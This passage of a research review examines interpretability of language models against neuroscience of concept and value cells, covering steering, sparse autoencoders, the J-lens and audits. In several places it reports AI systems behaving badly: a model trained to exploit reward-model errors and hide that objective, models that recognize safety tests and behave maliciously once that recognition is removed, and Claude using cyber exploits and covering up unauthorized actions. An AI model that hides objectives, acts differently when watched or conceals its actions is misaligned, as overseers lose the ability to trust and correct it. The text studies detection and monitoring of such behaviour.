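
*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) gives an early and much simpler example of changing a goal. It examined a small network trained to find cheese in a maze and identified 11 channels, each a grid of units covering the maze, that tracked where the cheese was. By editing one channel, the researchers could make the network head for a square they chose. On a measure of how likely the network was to follow the path to that square, editing that channel scored 0.647 in mazes of 13 by 13 squares, and editing all 11 scored 0.695. Moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must have had other ways to track it.

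It isn't clear that the edit changed a goal. If you convince a person who wants cheese that it is in the kitchen, they will walk there, but their goal is still to get cheese. The channels may represent the network's information about the cheese's location, while the tendency to approach cheese comes from how later layers use that information. To change the goal itself, researchers would have to make the network ignore cheese that it has correctly located, or seek something else.

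In the maze, the researchers also knew what the goal was. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they had the same advantage. They knew which behaviour they were looking for, could test for it easily, and could compare the model with a version from just before a short period of training. Marks and colleagues set a harder problem in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and had four teams investigate it without telling them about this objective. Three teams discovered it, using SAE features, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke the behaviour. This is encouraging for audits, but it doesn't imply that the objective had a single location or that anyone could have removed it there.

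### Side effects and shared directions

If traits share directions, a change to one can affect another. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. In preventative steering, developers add a persona vector to the model's activity while training it on examples of an unwanted trait, then remove the vector afterwards. This is meant to reduce how much the training builds the trait into the weights. Earlier evaluators had recommended the technique because models kept their general knowledge.

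Tang and colleagues also measured how often the models complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test. The table compares models trained without steering to models trained with the strongest steering they tried.

| Model | Trait steered | Trait after steering | Harmful compliance, no steering | Harmful compliance, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
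| Qwen2.5 7B | Hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |

The hallucination vector increased the models' refusals of harmful requests far more than it reduced their hallucinations. Accuracy on a general-knowledge test changed by at most 2.1 percentage points within any series of steering strengths, so a developer who checked only knowledge and the target trait would have missed the change in refusals. The side effect was mostly welcome here, but the sycophancy vector made Llama slightly more compliant with harmful requests on HarmBench.

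These numbers don't prove that refusal and hallucination share a direction. Training on the hallucination examples seems to have weakened refusal on its own, and the steering may have blocked much of that damage. Steering with a random vector of the same size would have helped separate the two explanations, but the study compared only persona vectors. Each result also comes from a single run.

Overlap between vectors seems to matter more in some cases than in others. In *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors for being nervous and being careless had a correlation of 0.601, yet steering towards nervousness changed nervousness much more than carelessness. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) combined traits in pairs and found that they interfered with each other only when steering could readily change both. Traits that the models already showed by default were stable. With Anthropic's emotion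 vectors, steering away from "loving" or "calm" made Claude less sycophantic but also harsher. When "calm" was strongly reduced, the model swore at a user who thought their paintings predicted the future and told the user to see a psychiatrist immediately. Steering with these vectors may never produce an answer that is both kind and frank, although the unsteered model gave a reasonable one.

### The same dilemma in text and in pictures

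All the directions so far came from text, and researchers tested them on text. A model with modality-invariant values would at least make the same choice whether a dilemma was presented as text or as a picture, but very few studies have checked this.

The most direct comparison is in *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026). Yang, Xu and colleagues generated more than 84,000 variations on moral dilemmas, each with a cartoon-like scene, and gave them to six models in three forms. In the first, the model read a short description. In the second, it wrote out what the picture showed, including any text in it, and decided from that description. In the third, it decided directly from the picture.

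In one experiment, only the number of people changed. When Llama 3.2 90B read the dilemma, its probability of acting was 0.1 if that meant sacrificing ten people to save one, and 0.6 if it meant sacrificing one to save ten. When it saw the picture, the probability stayed between 0.30 and 0.35. LLaVA-1.6 34B acted with a probability of about 0.1 when it read the dilemma, but almost always acted when it saw the picture. In most models, preferences between kinds of people and animals also shrank towards zero with pictures. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger of two Qwen models were more consistent, so the problem may shrink in better models. All six models are now well behind the most capable ones.

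Yang and colleagues compare the picture results to fast, intuitive thinking in people. Another explanation fits the data at least as well: a model that acts at the same rate whether one person or ten would die is failing to use the numbers, rather than following a different value. The information was available, since the pictures contained the written dilemma and the models could copy out that text almost perfectly when asked. Their choices were usually closer to the text version when they had first written a description. Similarly, when facts were edited in models that generate pictures, putting the new fact into words helped it appear in the image. In both cases, a model may have information that it doesn't use well until it appears as text.

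Refusals changed too. Gemini 2.5 Flash often declined to answer dilemmas presented as text but almost never declined when they were presented as pictures. This is more worrying for safety than the shift in preferences, because it suggests that training a model to be cautious with text may not make it equally cautious with pictures.

Other benchmarks use pictures but don't isolate their effect. *MM-MoralBench* (2024) has 1,160 scenarios that split a moral violation between a picture and a character's speech bubble, so neither contains the whole question. *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (2026) uses 2,566 image-text pairs, labelled by whether the picture or the text mainly conveys the violation. It tests whether a model's judgment stays the same after changes that shouldn't matter.

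None of these studies looked inside the models, and nobody seems to have compared the direction for a value or trait in text with the one in pictures. Researchers could do this fairly easily by building one persona vector from Yang's written dilemmas and another from the pictures, measuring the angle between them, and testing whether subtracting each vector changes the model's choices on both the written and the picture versions. Until someone runs this experiment, developers have no good reason to assume that a vector that suppresses a trait in conversation will also suppress it when the model acts on camera images.

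### Neurons that code value in the brain

Neuroscientists use "value" in a narrower sense, for how much a person or animal wants something at the moment. The amygdala contains both concept cells and neurons that track this kind of value, so it is a good place to compare the two. Jenison and colleagues (2011) recorded from the amygdalas of patients who were deciding how much they would pay for foods, and found 16 neurons whose firing changed in proportion to the value the patient placed on an item.

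*A view-based decision mechanism for rewards in the primate amygdala* describes 233 neurons recorded while monkeys chose between two objects that they saw one after the other. Of these, 48 were "object-value" neurons. Each responded to one object and not the other, and responded more or less strongly depending on that object's current value. Another 69 were "view-based" neurons, which signalled the value of whichever object the monkey was looking at.

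Both types differ considerably from concept cells. An object-value neuron is selective for an object, but its response changes with the object's value, whereas a concept cell responds to its preferred person in a nearly all-or-none way. View-based neurons generalize across objects that share a value rather than across pictures and names that share an identity. Roughly, a concept cell for a banana would fire to its picture and its name whether or not the patient was hungry, while a value neuron might fire to a banana before lunch and hardly at all afterwards.

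Neurons that signal value and neurons that signal choice were ends of a continuum, and some neurons in the amygdala carry both kinds of information. According to *Functions of primate amygdala neurons in economic decisions and social decision simulation*, amygdala neurons in monkeys signal the value of the options and which one the animal chose. Some neurons switch from signalling value to signalling the choice as the decision develops. These neurons are more closely tied to behavior than anything researchers have found in concept cells, although a recording alone can't show that they cause the choice.

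*Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom* notes that amygdala lesions alter economic decisions in both monkeys and people, which is some evidence that the region matters. Brain scans of healthy volunteers also suggest that it does. In *Valence Encoding Signals in the Human Amygdala and the Willingness to Eat*, Tiedemann, Alink and colleagues (2020) identified patterns of amygdala activity for liked and disliked foods in 30 hungry people, then used them to predict which foods the same people would agree to eat in a separate scan. But a scan averages over too many neurons to show whether concept cells contributed.

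The monkeys saw only visual objects, so these recordings can't show whether value neurons are invariant across modalities. In patients, researchers could find a concept cell for a food, let the patient eat that food until they no longer want it, and then present its picture, name and smell again. If the cell kept firing as before while nearby neurons stopped firing, the brain would be representing what the food is separately from how much the patient wants it.

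## What does the coding question imply about the limits of interpretability?

Interpretability could fall short even if every neuron or feature in a model represented a single concept. A label that fits the texts researchers tried may be wrong for others, a part with a clear label may have little effect on the model's behaviour, and a dangerous behaviour may depend on activity that nobody has labelled. Neuroscientists have faced versions of these problems with far less access to the brain than researchers have to models, so their experience helps show which of these limits better access removes.

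### Labels that change with the text

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, labelled units in BERT, a language model from Google, by reading the ten sentences that activated each one most. With sentences from the question site Quora, unit 221 in the final layer seemed to detect questions about the meaning of songs. In the same model, but with sentences from Wikipedia, the unit seemed to detect historical events, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. When the sentences came from novels, its top examples described characters handling small objects, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

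The two annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were a unit's top examples and which were random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for units, compared with 14% of the random sets, so they weren't simply imagining the patterns. But the average unit had 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this by where the sentences lie in activation space. Each collection has its own region, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The sentences farthest along any direction therefore tend to be close together, and so similar, whatever the direction represents. Similarly, the northernmost people in a country may share a dialect, but "north" doesn't mean that dialect, and the northernmost people in the next country speak another one. As this explanation predicts, random directions produced patterns about as often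 as the units did (82%).

Some directions did keep their meaning across collections. The researchers sorted the text in each collection into five groups by a unit's activity and looked for words whose frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. In any one collection, 23–30% of unit-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with the 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% did so in all four collections, but almost none would by chance. A label can therefore be general, but one collection of text isn't enough to show that it is.

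This is weaker evidence against the readable neurons reported in 2026. Bolukbasi's units were single coordinates of the residual stream, where superposition is more likely than among neurons in MLP blocks. Tigges and colleagues also checked their descriptions by having a model write new text from them. Shone and Dunlap labelled neurons by their output vectors, so their labels don't depend on finding the right sentences, but researchers still need to know when each neuron will be active.

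testingthewaters would like to see the 2026 methods tried on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safety training), random words, rare tokens that make models behave strangely, and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt itself. The list also includes system prompts and documents that developers emphasized in training. The suggested test is whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than simply reading the prompt does. The post has no experiments of its own, but safety researchers most need labels to hold on inputs like these. I would add photographs and speech, since nobody has tested the 2026 neuron descriptions on them.

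More samples of ordinary text can't replace such tests. If a description fits all of 10,000 random passages, the true rate of exceptions is probably below 3 in 10,000, because a rate that high would produce at least one exception about 95% of the time. But this estimate applies only to passages drawn in the same way, and a jailbreak is a deliberately unusual input.

### Random networks get good scores too

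An SAE can also produce readable features from a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on several versions of Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

- the trained model
- the model with every weight replaced by a random number, keeping the mean and variance of each set of weights
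- the same, but with the trained token vectors left in place
- the model as it was before any training
- a control, in which the trained model received a new random vector each time a token appeared, so that no word ever looked the same twice

For each SAE, a language model wrote explanations of 100 randomly chosen features. It then used the explanations to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones where each feature was active. The scores for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The difference between trained and random versions was clearer in small models, which fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues for single-layer models.

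A random network can score well because it preserves information about which words are present. Suppose the input is $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z}$, where $\mathbf{z}$ lists the strengths of many features, nearly all of them zero, and the columns of $D$ are their directions. Multiplying by random weights $W$ gives

$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\,\mathbf{z}$$

The directions have changed, but the same few features are active at the same strengths, so an SAE may still find them. A feature that responds only to the word "horse" is easy to explain, even if the network has learned nothing about horses. Real networks also have nonlinear steps, but random networks with such steps still produced sparse output in small simulations.

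Heap and colleagues did find that one measure separates trained models from random ones: the entropy of a feature's activity over different tokens, or how widely the activity is spread. A feature that responds only to "horse" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to "horse", "mare", "pony" and "stallion" has 2 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models, as we would expect if their features became more abstract, but not in the random versions. But the control also had high entropy, because a feature that responds to nothing in particular spreads over many tokens too. A convincing abstract feature therefore needs both high entropy and a good explanation score. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average explanation score is not evidence that SAEs have found something of value in trained models, though they don't conclude that SAEs find nothing of value there.

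Claims of invariance need similar controls. If an SAE has 65,000 features, and each responds to a random 1% of pictured concepts and a random 1% of words, then an average of 6.5 features will respond to both a picture of a horse and the word "horse" by chance. Researchers should therefore check how often features respond to mismatched pairs, such as a picture of a horse and the word "tax". They should also use mismatched pairs when comparing vectors. In the untrained image network that Liang and colleagues tested, pairs of inputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.99, so a high similarity between a picture and its name may not be evidence of a shared concept.

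Randomizing weights could also show where the sharing arises. In a chat model, researchers could keep the trained vision encoder, adapter and token vectors but randomize the language model's layers. If just as many features still responded to matching pictures and words, training those layers could not be the reason for the sharing. Researchers also need to know how high a similarity to expect from a truly shared direction, which Lee and colleagues measured by training two SAEs on the same modality.

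### Selective units that do little

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues tested whether the units that are easiest to label are also the ones that matter. For each unit in several image-recognition networks, they calculated a class selectivity index,

$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activity for the class it responds to most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all the others. A unit with an average of 8 for cats and 2 for everything else scores 0.6. The researchers then silenced units and measured how far the network's accuracy fell. Class selectivity was a poor predictor of the damage, so a researcher who looks for cat neurons may be studying units that the network could do without.

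But overall accuracy is a coarse measure. If a network recognizes 1,000 equally common classes and can't recognize one of them without a certain unit, silencing that unit lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Later that year, Zhou, Sun and colleagues looked at individual classes in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They confirmed that a unit's selectivity doesn't predict its effect on overall accuracy, but found that selectivity helps predict which units matter for a particular class.

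In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) changed the class selectivity of units during training. Reducing it improved one network's accuracy by more than two percentage points, while increasing it made networks less accurate. Networks evidently don't need units that are selective for whole classes. But a unit with low class selectivity can still have a clear meaning. A wheel detector, for example, would score low because it would respond to cars, bicycles and prams.

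Language models show a similar mismatch between what a part represents and what it does. Of the three features that seemed to represent blue in the sapphire example, only one affected the answer. In a May 2026 note on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behaviour.

The mismatch can also occur within a single concept's direction. Gurnee and colleagues (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026) built concept vectors for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its activity just before it answered prompts asking it to "Tell me about" a concept. They split each vector into a part made of J-lens vectors, which are directions that tend to make the model say particular words, and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance.

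The researchers then asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as sports, and name it. They tried to replace its choice, for example soccer with rugby, by changing its activity at every token. The J-lens part of the vectors moved the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. The remainder, scaled to the same size, did so in only 5%, and even that effect disappeared when the researchers stopped the remainder from changing the J-lens directions in later layers. A probe could therefore detect a concept very accurately while relying mostly on activity that has little effect on what the model reports.

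The remainder may matter for other tasks, since the model could still write fluently and parse its input when the researchers suppressed the J-lens part.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

Silencing parts of a system doesn't always explain how it works either. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in 1970s computers and game consoles. They could record all of its 3,510 transistors, and engineers already knew how it worked. They treated three games, including *Donkey Kong*, as the chip's "behaviours".

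"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes removing transistors one at a time from a simulated microprocessor that ran three video games. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 affected only one or two games because they perform small steps, such as part of an addition, that some games need and others don't. Calling one of them a "*Donkey Kong* transistor" would therefore misdescribe its function. The activity of some transistors also tracked the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although representing brightness wasn't their function. The methods found real patterns in the data but didn't reveal how the chip processes information.

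This warning is more serious for people who study artificial networks than for neuroscientists. A neuroscientist can hope that the problem is a lack of data, but Jonas and Kording had complete recordings of the microprocessor and could remove any part of it, as researchers can with an artificial network.

The comparison isn't perfect, because the chip and the game are separate. The same transistors run any program, so there is no reason for one of them to be about *Donkey Kong*. A network's weights have to contain both the general machinery and what the network has learned, and training can give a neuron a meaning related to that content. Researchers can also test an explanation by predicting what a specific change will do, a stricter test than removing a part to see what breaks. When Arora and colleagues changed the neurons that represented the state in a two-step question about a city,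 the model's answer changed accordingly.

Such tests reveal the steps of a computation more easily than how the model carries out each step. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. The J-lens showed "arithmetic" in the earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". The model seems to have squared three and then subtracted two, but the readings don't explain how it got from three to nine. Knowing the steps is enough for many safety purposes. Someone who wants to know whether a model is planning a fraud doesn't need to know how it multiplies. Predicting how a model will behave in a new situation is harder, and may require knowing how it carries out each step.

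### What a dictionary leaves out

SAEs leave part of a model's activity unexplained. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much this matters by replacing the residual stream in one layer with an SAE's reconstruction of it. After the replacement, the model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power.

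Bushnaq argues that papers report this loss in a way that hides it. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 normally, 2.3 with the SAE's reconstruction and 12.0 when researchers set the layer's activity to zero. The SAE then "recovers" 97% of the loss, but a rise of 0.3 could still undo most of the benefit of a much larger training run. Neel Nanda broadly agreed but replied that converting loss into computing power is difficult, and he guessed that SAEs could still be useful. Newer SAEs may also raise the loss less.

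The missing part could contain something dangerous, because SAE training favours common features. If a feature is active in a share $p$ of tokens with strength $s$, leaving it out adds roughly

$$p\,s^2$$

to the average squared error. A feature active at strength 1 in one token in a thousand adds 0.001. A disposition active at strength 10, but only in one token in ten million, adds 0.00001. An SAE that has room for only one of them will learn the first. If the disposition never becomes active in the SAE's training text, it adds nothing to the error, and a larger dictionary won't help. The model that brought up Israeli food only if the year was 2027 shows how narrow such a condition can be.

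A rare behaviour can still use common features. A model that deceives its developers once in ten million conversations might use the same features for secrecy and lying that it uses when it reads crime novels. In a model trained to write malicious code, the J-lens detected the words "secretly" and "trick". But shared features would be much less reassuring if the monitor had never been exposed to the situation in which the behaviour occurs.

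Studying neurons directly avoids the reconstruction problem, but descriptions of neurons are also incomplete. They could be least accurate for rare inputs, because there are few examples to learn from.

For these reasons, an audit that finds nothing is much less informative than one that finds a problem. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Nanda as optimistic that interpretability can "demonstrate" misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little". Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden dangerous disposition, and an audit would detect it half the time and never raise a false alarm. Detecting one would settle the question, but finding nothing would lower the chance only to 5.3%.

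### What access to a network changes

Researchers can do nearly everything to an open network that they would like to do to a brain.

| | Human MTL | Network with available weights |
|---|---|---|
| Units recorded in a session | A few dozen of about a billion | All of them |
| Inputs | About 100 pictures in a screening session | As many as the computing budget allows |
| Repeating an input | The response varies | The response is the same |
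| Silencing one chosen unit | Almost never possible | Easy |
| Comparing with an untrained version | Impossible | Easy |

Several difficulties in studying concept cells come from neuroscientists' limited access to the brain's neurons, so we shouldn't expect the same difficulties to limit interpretability. Neuroscientists have to estimate how sparse the code is from a tiny sample of neurons, and their electrodes miss neurons that stay silent. In an artificial network, researchers can count the active neurons. They can also test whether a neuron contributes to an answer, instead of inferring its role from when it fires or from brain damage that affects millions of neurons at once.

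Other lessons apply to both neural networks and human concept cells. How selective a unit or cell appears depends on the stimuli tested. It can respond to both a picture and a name without responding to them in the same way. And someone who chooses the concept after seeing the responses will nearly always find one that fits. Researchers have to address these problems by using more varied inputs and making predictions in advance, because better recordings don't solve them.

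Researchers also can't search a network exhaustively, even with complete access to it. If either of two neurons is enough to produce an answer, silencing only one has no effect, and a researcher who tests each alone might wrongly conclude that neither matters. GPT-J's 459,000 MLP neurons form about 105 billion pairs, so nobody could test them all, let alone larger groups. Some methods estimate many effects at once, but only approximately.

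Outside researchers don't have this level of access to the strongest models, whose weights are private. testingthewaters points out that outsiders also don't know whether Goodfire's methods would work on those models' unpublished architectures.

### From full explanation to useful tools

The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic no longer have full explanation as their main aim. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues) announced that the Google DeepMind team had switched from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on the way to making advanced AI safe, and planned to judge its progress by experimental results on those problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar change at Anthropic. That team used to aim at a full understanding of how networks work, and now concentrates on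 research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey's reasons are partly about urgency. Claude and other AI systems have used cyber exploits against real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators need to know why. Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less useful, because newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

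The J-lens suits these aims because it gives a quick reading in words. For each layer $\ell$, Gurnee and colleagues calculate

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

where $\mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at token $t$, and $\mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}$ is the stream in the last layer at the same token or a later one. The average covers a thousand texts. Multiplying a layer's activity by $J_\ell$, and then by the matrix that the model uses to choose its next token, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are the ones that this activity would, on average, make the model more likely to say at some point.

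Gurnee and colleagues compare these representations to the global workspace, a theory of consciousness in which the brain makes a small part of its activity available to many specialized processes at once. According to the theory, people can report and reason about what is in the workspace, while most processing happens outside it. They take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, and their questions led to some of the experiments in the final version of Gurnee and colleagues' paper.

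The J-lens selects directions by their effect on a model's output, which partly answers the objection that labelled parts may do nothing. It has also produced words for what the model recognized in an image of a face, and for the biological function of a protein given only as a sequence. A word's direction can therefore be active when the input isn't a word, as modality invariance would require, but these are single examples without the controls needed for a general claim.

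The J-lens leaves out even more than an SAE does. Its directions accounted for at most 10% of the variance in any layer's activity. Without an extension, it has no directions for concepts that take more than one token to write, and its readings are mostly unintelligible in the first third of the model. Ayonrinde and Lindsey made it more reliable by sorting activity into clusters and calculating a separate matrix for each. In practice, their method mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. This reduces noise but could make the lens less reliable for unusual activity.

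Even an incomplete reading of a model's representations can reveal something that is missing from its answers. In safety tests, the J-lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had recognized the test. When the researchers removed these representations, the model showed malicious behaviour that it had not shown before. A developer who relied only on the original answers would have overestimated the model's safety.

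Gurnee and colleagues also used the workspace to change behaviour. They trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even without interruptions, and removing the representations that training had added largely reversed the improvement. In this case, researchers changed a disposition through representations they could read, although they first had to train those representations into the model.

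*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) translates activity into whole sentences. One copy of the model describes an activity vector in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the vector from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so a description that leaves out too much scores badly. But training doesn't directly require the descriptions to be true, and a fluent sentence can sound more convincing than a list of words. The researchers therefore checked their findings with other methods. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

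Cammarata still thinks fully explaining a network is a realistic goal, because he expects readable neurons to make networks much easier to study than most researchers had feared. Lindsey puts more weight on monitors that inspect a model's activity directly, and thinks improving, evaluating and deploying them is increasingly urgent.
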